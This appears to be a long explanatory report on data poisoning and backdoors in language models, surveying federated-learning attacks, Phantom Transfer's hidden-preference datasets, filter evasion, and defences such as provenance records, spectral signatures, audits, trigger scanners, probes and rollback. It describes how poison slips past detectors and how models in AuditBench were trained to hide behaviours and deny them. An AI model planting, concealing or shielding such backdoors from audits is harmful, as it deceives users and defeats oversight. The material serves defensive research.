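The example is too easy for the defender, because real participants have different data and so send different changes. Suppose that seven honest participants send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and three attackers each send 0.4. No value looks suspicious, since an honest participant sent 0.4 too. But the median falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and so does a trimmed mean that discards the three highest and three lowest values. The attackers can repeat this in every round.

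Theory gives the same warning. For the trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* derives an error that is roughly proportional to

*α*/√*k* + 1/√(*kn*)

where *α* is the share of corrupt participants and *k* is the number of examples that each participant holds. With 10% corrupt participants, 100 examples each and 1,000 participants, the two terms are 0.01 and about 0.003. Recruiting more participants shrinks 1/√(*kn*) but leaves *α*/√*k* unchanged. The remaining error gets smaller only if each participant has more data, which makes honest updates more alike and leaves attackers less room to hide.

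Larger models give attackers more room to shift the weights without standing out. Suppose that honest participants' changes to each of *d* weights typically differ from their average by *s*. An honest update is then a distance of about *s*√*d* from the average update. A malicious update that shifts every weight by *s*/2 from the average is only half as far away, so it looks more typical than the honest ones. The attackers' shifts add up because they are all in the same direction, while the differences among honest updates largely cancel out. *Cronus* (2019) names the large number of weights as the root cause of this weakness.

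Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that when 20% of the participants training an image classifier were corrupt, their small, coordinated changes could get past the defences of the time and cut one model's accuracy by 50%. In other tests, the same share planted backdoors without reducing accuracy.

### Tests on language models

Robust averaging can also fail when a harmful update looks like a helpful one. In Ye, Chai and colleagues' *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), malicious participants trained their copies of the shared model to answer harmful requests. This lowered the shared model's safety score by up to 70 percentage points, and the best of six existing defences recovered only 4 points. The researchers explain that honest participants were also teaching the model to answer in detail without refusing, so the server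 couldn't tell the harmful updates from the honest ones.

A different defence worked much better. After combining the updates, the server briefly trained the shared model on examples of safe and helpful answers, which raised the safety score by up to 69 points. But this attack had no trigger, and a backdoor might survive this extra training, as several did in the experiments on later safety training.

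In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in three models with about 7 billion weights each. Up to four of ten participants were malicious. Two existing defences, FLAME and FreqFed, often made little difference. One attack, meant to make Llama 2 respond negatively when a trigger appeared, succeeded 92% of the time with no defence, 84% with FLAME and 94% with FreqFed.

Those defences look for updates that stand out, but Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious updates were unusually similar to each other, because the attackers shared a goal while honest participants had varied data. Their defence compares the direction of every pair of updates, links the pairs that are very similar, and excludes participants whose pattern of links differs from the majority's. Against the same attack on Llama 2, it cut the success rate to zero.

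The researchers say their defence kept attack success rates below 10%, but their results include higher rates, such as 21% for one jailbreak backdoor in Llama 2. The defence also wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest participants. At that rate, it would discard about 23 useful updates in a round with 1,000 honest participants. It might repeatedly discard updates from the same people if they belong to a small group, such as speakers of a rare language, that sends unusually similar updates. Attackers who know about the defence could also try to make their updates less alike.

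All these defences assume that most participants send clean updates, which may be false even if every participant is honest. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) scattered poisoned examples among ten honest participants, as might happen if they all downloaded the same public dataset. The backdoor worked about 95% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned, and more than 70% of the time when 2% was.

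Zhao and colleagues then varied how many participants held poisoned data. FreqFed and another defence, Krum, which favours updates close to the rest, kept the attack success rate near zero when fewer than half of the participants were affected, but failed when a majority were. Both also reduced accuracy on the ordinary task by 1% to 2% on average. The paper calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against scattered poison, which is too strong because these two protected the model well when only a minority of participants held poisoned data.

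FreqFed did well in this study but badly in Chen and colleagues' tests, possibly because Zhao and colleagues gave all participants similar data, so updates from the poisoned minority stood out. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the data differed more from one participant to another, which is more realistic and makes honest updates harder to recognise. A developer should therefore test a defence with data that varies as much as its own participants' data does.

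Some federated systems encrypt updates so that the server can read only their sum. This protects participants' privacy, but it generally prevents the server from taking the median of the updates or comparing them.

### Controls on updates and their costs

The most direct defense is to limit each contributor's influence. If a developer counts at most five votes from each account in an update, an attacker who wants 200 votes needs 40 accounts. The developer can also ignore an answer's votes until several unconnected people have judged it. These limits also discard honest feedback. A cap discards votes from the heaviest users, who may know the product best, and a rule that requires agreement discards nearly all votes on obscure subjects, where the model may need the most help. Clipping, which limits the size of each participant's update to the model, slows learning from honest participants with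 unusual data, such as a clinic that treats a rare disease.

Delaying an update gives staff time to find fake accounts and sudden campaigns before the model learns from them. But if a developer holds all feedback for a month, for example, the model keeps making known mistakes for a month longer. That is tolerable for most factual errors but less so for a security flaw in the code it writes.

The trade-off is hardest for safety classifiers, the separate models that screen requests, because developers want to update them soon after a new jailbreak appears. In *Rapid Poison* (June 2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues severely degraded a safety classifier by poisoning the examples used to update it. A developer could use a temporary, narrow block against a new jailbreak while checking the examples for the full update, but the block would probably miss variations and catch some harmless requests.

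Every new version should also pass a fixed set of safety tests that user feedback can't change. The developer needs to compare its results with those of both the previous version and an early trusted one. If each weekly update lowers the refusal rate by half a percentage point, no single week's drop looks alarming, but the total after 20 weeks is 10 points.

Strict tests delay good updates as well as bad ones. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of failing a sound model, the model will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Rerunning failed tests on fresh prompts reduces these false alarms but takes more time. Fixed tests also become outdated, so the developer has to add new ones without dropping the old. A missing test is dangerous too. For example, GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that decided the release measured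 flattery.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. This limits the harm from a bad update and exposes the model to requests that testers didn't think of. But most users wait longer for improvements, and a small trial may not reveal a rare backdoor. A trigger that appears 100 times a day across the whole service would appear only about once a day in a release to 1% of users, and staff could easily miss a single bad answer. A trial can also mislead if the developer judges the new version by its popularity, as OpenAI found when the users who tried the flattering model seemed to like it.

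Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model when something goes wrong. The developer has to keep that version ready to run, along with a record of the data behind each update. It also has to keep the suspect feedback out of future training, or the next version will learn the same behaviour. Users lose every improvement made since the earlier version, including any security fixes, and they lose more the longer the poisoning goes unnoticed. Because poisoning can go unnoticed for many updates, a developer that updates its model every day needs to keep copies from well before the previous day.

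## Screening data, auditing the trained model and recovering

A poisoned example is easiest to deal with before a model learns from it. At that point the developer only has to delete a line from a dataset, while a backdoor found after release can require months of retraining. But some poison gets past every check on the data, so the developer also has to examine the finished model and be ready to repair it.

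### Provenance records

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record where every example came from. For web text, this means a stable address and the time of collection. For synthetic data, it means the name of the model that wrote each example, since models can pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning. Developers should also log every filter and edit that later changed the data.

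These records are most useful once someone suspects a source. If a data supplier turns out to have employed a saboteur, the developer can remove everything that supplier sent, including examples that look harmless. But the developer can have an accurate record of an anonymous web page and still not know who wrote it or why. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous text less weight. This would also give less weight to a lot of useful technical advice that people post anonymously on the web.

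A complete record would also cover the weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider storing a snapshot after every training step, but expect this to create major storage problems. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one snapshot takes 2 terabytes, and 100,000 of them take 200 petabytes. Keeping occasional checkpoints, along with the data order and random seeds, takes less storage and lets an auditor rerun a disputed stretch of training. However, two runs of the same large training job usually don't produce identical weights, so the auditor may struggle to tell tampering from ordinary variation.

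### Duplicates, odd words and content filters

An attacker who needs hundreds of pages may reuse much of the same text. To find near-duplicates, a developer can break each page into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The similarity of two pages is the number of different sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. If each page has 1,000 different sequences and they share 800, their similarity is 800/1,200, or about 67%. The attacker can lower this figure by having a language model reword every page.

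Rewording helps an attacker less when the trigger has to stay the same, because a trigger word will be unusually common in the data. A word-frequency check looks for such words by comparing the dataset with a trusted one. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried such a check on a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. It caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A language model that read each example also caught all the poisoned ones, but it flagged 6% of the other examples, some of which did contain bad answers.

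Even a very accurate content filter removes far more clean data than poison, because clean data is so much more common. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It removes about 248 poisoned documents and about 1 million clean ones. The two or three poisoned documents that remain are too few for any of the pretraining attacks described above, and the developer has lost only 1% of its data.

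That is workable if the poison is recognisable enough for the filter to reach 99%. It does little to help prove who attacked, because only about one in 4,000 removed documents is poisoned. An investigator reading one removed document a minute would take about 67 hours, on average, to find each poisoned one. If a second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would cut the removed set to about 245 poisoned and 10,000 clean documents. But similar filters tend to make similar mistakes.

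The attacker can also publish more poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. For 250 poisoned documents to get through, the attacker would have to plant 250,000. At their figure of 1,150 tokens per document, that is about 287 million tokens, less than 0.0003% of the data. An operation of that size is hard to get past duplicate checks or a limit on how many pages the developer takes from one source.

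An attacker who knows how a filter works can write examples that pass it, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the filter's details secret, even from most of their own staff. They also suggest planting known malicious samples from time to time. If the filter lets these through, someone may have tampered with it.

### Patterns in a model's activations

Developers can also screen examples by how a model processes them instead of by their text. As a model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which tend to be similar for similar inputs. In *activation clustering*, the developer runs the examples through a model and groups them by their activations. The examples in a small, separate group may be poisoned.

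The *spectral signatures* method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. This works when the poison itself causes much of the variation. Suppose that clean activations have a standard deviation of *s* in every direction, and that poison makes up a share *ε* of the data and shifts activations by a distance *δ* in one direction. The variance in that direction is then

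*s*² + *ε*(1 − *ε*)*δ*²

With 5% poison and a shift of 10*s*, the second term is 4.75*s*², so the direction stands out. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, the same shift adds only 0.00025*s*², which is too little to make the method select that direction. The shift would have to be about 630*s* for the second term to equal the first.

*GradSentry* (2026) identifies the same weakness in methods that compare or group examples. It scores each example separately by taking the gradient (the list of slopes that training would follow) at the model's output layer and measuring how evenly its strength is spread over different directions. It then removes examples where the spread is unusually even. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out that GradSentry is aimed at backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response, and that activation clustering and spectral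 signatures were meant for classifiers, where the poisoned examples share a label and form a distinct group. Poison in a language model may have none of these features.

### Rewriting the examples

A developer can also rewrite all the data instead of deciding which examples to remove. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a method that finds harmless examples similar to each training example in a trusted collection. A language model then uses these and the original to write a safe version, and the developer trains only on the new versions.

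They tested this against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table compares average attack success rates and, for one of the attacks, total running time.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which changes how the model trains | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
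| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting did not lower the models' average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks. It also helped against poison without a trigger. When 2% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) complied with rose from 2.1% to 72.0% without rewriting and to 33.4% with it.

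This is a large improvement, but the model still complies with a third of harmful requests, which is too many for release. Halloran and Bhatt also didn't compare rewriting the harmful examples with deleting them, which is often easy when the harm is obvious. And rewriting a pretraining dataset would mean generating trillions of tokens with a model the developer would first have to trust.

### Phantom Transfer

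Draganov and colleagues designed a dataset to defeat these defences. They asked a teacher model to answer 52,000 ordinary requests briefly, while privately telling it to love a particular target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, then every answer that a language model flagged for even the slightest favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. In a typical example, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary."

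They fine-tuned four student models on the data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target, but most of those trained on the poisoned data often did. The poisoning worked even when the student and teacher came from different companies, although such transfer is rare in subliminal learning with number lists.

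The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In a further test, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights named Reagan 96% of the time after training on the Reagan data, but named Catholicism 12% of the time after training on the Catholicism data. For a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 6% for Reagan and 38% for Catholicism. GPT-4.1, as the teacher, failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset.

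The team tried 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. No filter detected more than 6% of the poison in the main tests. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each of six defences.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model told the method and the target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
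| Rewording every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of less than about 20 percentage points could be chance. Rewording cut the poison's effect by about half or more for three of the four targets, though it never came close to eliminating it. The paper calls the reductions from the best defences marginal, which is too pessimistic about rewording. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but a real defender would not have samples of the poison to train it on.

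Language models given a description of the attack removed every poisoned example from four other disguised datasets and flagged almost no clean ones, so poor filters don't explain these failures. One of those datasets contained harmless-looking facts that gave a model a Hitler persona. In all four, something in each poisoned example matched the description. In Phantom Transfer, even the researchers can't say which features of the text carry the preference. They suspect that models learn in pretraining to associate slight differences in wording with particular people and places.

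The attack is much less practical for someone who can publish only a few pages. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. The toy model predicts this for behaviour without a trigger, because clean answers counteract it. A realistic attacker would therefore be a company that sells whole fine-tuning datasets, or a company whose model the developer uses to generate them.

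The planted trait was also only a preference, and the researchers didn't test whether the method could teach a model to write insecure code. They did make a version with a trigger, in which models favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of that dataset was poisoned, and the reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the preference, worked much worse.

It is unknown whether Halloran and Bhatt's method would do better than plain rewording here. Their method steers harmful text towards harmless text, and the Phantom Transfer examples already look harmless.

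### Auditing behaviour

After training, an auditor can question the model to look for hidden behaviour. In the Phantom Transfer tests, after a few direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, a judge model flagged the pro-Reagan models as suspicious in every evaluation. But it also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations, and it did much worse on the models with a trigger. Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to question another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

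*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing more broadly, on 56 models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and, in many cases, not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that needed only the models' answers, especially those that used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent. Models trained on documents about the hidden behaviour were easier to catch than those trained on demonstrations of it.

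Banerjee and Aarne are more doubtful and think behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. These views are compatible, because varied questions can reveal a tendency that affects many conversations but will seldom include an attacker's trigger phrase.

Some auditors try to bring out hidden behaviour by training the model a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this worked on all seven of the AuditBench models it used. The researchers started with 13 models but kept only those that showed their documented behaviour on more than 50% of suitable prompts, and much more often than an ordinary Qwen model did. Models with weaker behaviour would probably be harder to audit. Seven successes out of seven are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 65%.

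### Searching for the trigger

Early trigger searches dealt with image classifiers, which have a limited number of possible outputs. According to *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), most of these searches calculate a statistic for each class and flag the model if one class is an extreme outlier. This method is hard to apply to language models because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ outputs of just seven tokens.

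Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for triggers by getting the model to reproduce poisoned training examples. Models memorise some of their training data, and they often reproduce the poisoned examples most readily when prompted with the markers that normally surround a conversation. The scanner looks for pieces of text that recur in this output and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

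Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. It requires access to the weights, but users don't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour.

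The scanner's dependence on memorised text could be a problem when the trigger is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. When the model wrote 512 passages without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. This tested only free sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but it shows how little such a model may reveal about its backdoor.

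In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They released about 800 models with backdoors, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and tried several ways to find the triggers.

The simplest method was the most successful. It added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

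These results depend on the researchers including the trigger in the list of candidates and knowing where in the prompt it belonged, advantages a real auditor wouldn't have. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of those tokens takes 86 billion.

False alarms were common in models that were easy to jailbreak. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens turned an "unsafe" verdict into "safe", so finding the trigger at the top of the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious anyway. It is unfit for use, but its weakness isn't evidence of an attack, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety.

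### Examining the model's internals

Hughes and colleagues separated planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks by using the model's weights to measure how strongly each input engaged its refusal mechanism. A planted trigger seemed to make the model bypass that mechanism, which lowered the measure sharply, while most jailbreaks lowered it less. Keeping only the candidates that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the false alarms but kept nearly all of the planted triggers. An auditor can therefore list suspected triggers from the model's behaviour, then use its internals to shorten the list.

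Another approach uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that probes could predict almost perfectly when the company's sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. But a probe works only when the trigger is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to establishing beforehand that it is safe. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which how well probes worked depended heavily on how much of the data was poisoned. Matsuoka warns that an attacker who knows about a probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

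However, avoiding detection can make an attack less effective. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors while forcing the model's activations on clean inputs to stay close to those of the original model. Excluding one model that the method ruined, backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time. The success rate of backdoors meant to stop refusals fell from about 39% to 9%.

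| Audit | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions (Draganov and colleagues) | The model's answers | 100% of evaluations without a trigger; much lower with one | 30% of evaluations of a clean model |
| Memory-based scanner (Microsoft) | The weights | 36 of 41 models with fixed outputs | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | The feared behaviour, the trigger's position and a list that contains it | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many jailbreaks also score highly |

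Because the tests used different models and backdoors, the table can't show which audit is best. Li, Liu and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, so a developer has good reason to combine several. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends also monitoring what an agent does while it is in use. A rule that stops an agent from sending passwords to unknown servers works whether a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake caused the attempt.

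### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Once a developer has seen a model misbehave, it can search the training data for the cause. An example's effect on the weights may reveal that it is responsible even when its content does not. The rule that predicts whether clean training strengthens a backdoor also applies here. If the product of two examples' gradients is positive, a training step on one also makes the other more likely. The developer can therefore multiply each training example's gradient by that of a bad answer and rank the examples by the result. This used to take too much computation for large datasets, but Reddy and colleagues greatly reduced the amount needed by compressing the gradients and using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips.

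They tested the method on two models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code. They compared the models' harmful answers on other subjects with 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where 50% would be chance.

Even 86.5% accuracy is too low to pick out a few harmful examples in a large dataset. If the scores of clean and harmful examples follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 20% of the clean examples would catch about 76% of the harmful ones, and one that flags 1% would catch about 22%. At the Qwen model's accuracy, the same cut-offs would catch 32% and 3%. Developers can use this kind of tracing to decide which sources to investigate, but they can't use it to prove that a particular document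 caused the problem.

Reddy and colleagues also used the method as a filter. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, that was most similar to a collection of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of a standard jailbreak fell from 47.7% to 37% in a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% in a Llama model and from 48% to 41% in an OLMo model. The "up to 22%" reduction in the paper's summary is the relative drop for Qwen. Removing instead the 20% that a language model rated least safe made almost no difference.

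Nobody had planted the harmful examples in Tulu 3, so the test covered accidental damage. An attacker could try to write poison whose gradients look ordinary. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour to start from, which makes it more useful after an incident than against an unknown backdoor. To confirm a suspected cause, the developer can retrain without the highest-scoring examples and compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number at random.

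### Earlier checkpoints and retraining

The most reliable repair is to return to a checkpoint saved before the poison entered and repeat the later training on clean data. The earlier the poison entered, the more training the developer has to repeat. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the shorter stages that followed.

Pretraining poison is much more expensive to undo. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears, on average, after 0.4% of the run, so hardly any checkpoint is completely clean. A checkpoint from a fifth of the way through would have been trained on about 50, fewer than the 100 that failed to create the gibberish backdoor. The developer might remove the remaining poison and restart from there, saving a fifth of the cost. But those 50 documents could leave a partial backdoor that later poison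 would strengthen. Banerjee and Aarne say that having to restart a leading model's training would be "financially catastrophic".

Repairs that take less computing power are less reliable. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Deleting half of the attention heads (parts that relate words in the input to each other) cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' score on a general-knowledge test by about a quarter. With 90% pruning, the models lost nearly all their general knowledge, yet backdoors for negative answers became more effective. Matsuoka describes better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which pushes a model's activations towards bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. This made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger,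 though researchers have shown this only for the models they tested.

Before changing anything, the developer should save the suspect weights, the data and the logs, or it may never find out what happened. It then has to find any models derived from the suspect one, because other models may have been trained on its answers and customers may have fine-tuned their own versions. Rolling back the main model, as a developer would after a bad live update, doesn't repair these other models.

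Users also need to know which versions were affected, between which dates and in what circumstances. Replacing a coding assistant doesn't fix the programs it has already written, so customers have to know which code to check. Publishing the exact trigger would help them search their records, but it would also help attackers exploit copies still in use. That risk lasts longest for open-weight models, which the developer can't recall. A sensible order is to tell affected customers privately, give them time to switch and then publish the details.

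### Laws, guidance and proposals

The clearest legal requirement is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. The article doesn't set a detection rate or require any particular audit. Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules and to inform the businesses that use it.

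These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the date for products to 2 August 2028. A general-purpose language model isn't automatically high-risk, but a company that builds a hiring system on one will have to consider whether the model was poisoned.

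NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 guide to secure development practices for generative AI recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and track its provenance where possible. NIST's classification of attacks also recommends publishing hashes for web datasets.

OWASP's recommendations, also voluntary, are more practical. They include keeping a machine-readable list of a model's data and components, vetting suppliers, tracking dataset versions and testing models with simulated attacks. OWASP also suggests storing user-supplied information in a searchable database instead of training on it, so that the operator can correct it without retraining. Its advice to watch the training loss is weaker, since in the SilentCall experiment the loss was almost the same whether or not the backdoor worked. A company could follow all of these recommendations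 without knowing how much poison its checks would catch.

Banerjee and Aarne's report, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes four actions for the American government:

- **Simulated attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
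- **Voluntary NIST standards.** These would have three levels, for attackers with budgets of up to about $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion.
- **A centre for sharing information.** AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would warn each other about attacks. The companies would need legal protection, because existing exemptions from competition law may not cover the sharing of information about poisoning.
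- **Research programmes.** Government research agencies would hire three managers to fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody can fully trust.

The simulated attacks would probably add most to what defenders know, because published detection rates come mainly from small models and from backdoors researchers planted themselves. Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to run such an exercise for pretraining, where the poison has to survive every later stage. Their proposals also focus on the most advanced models, so they would give little direct help to a hospital or small software company that fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint, even though such organizations may be the least able to check it.
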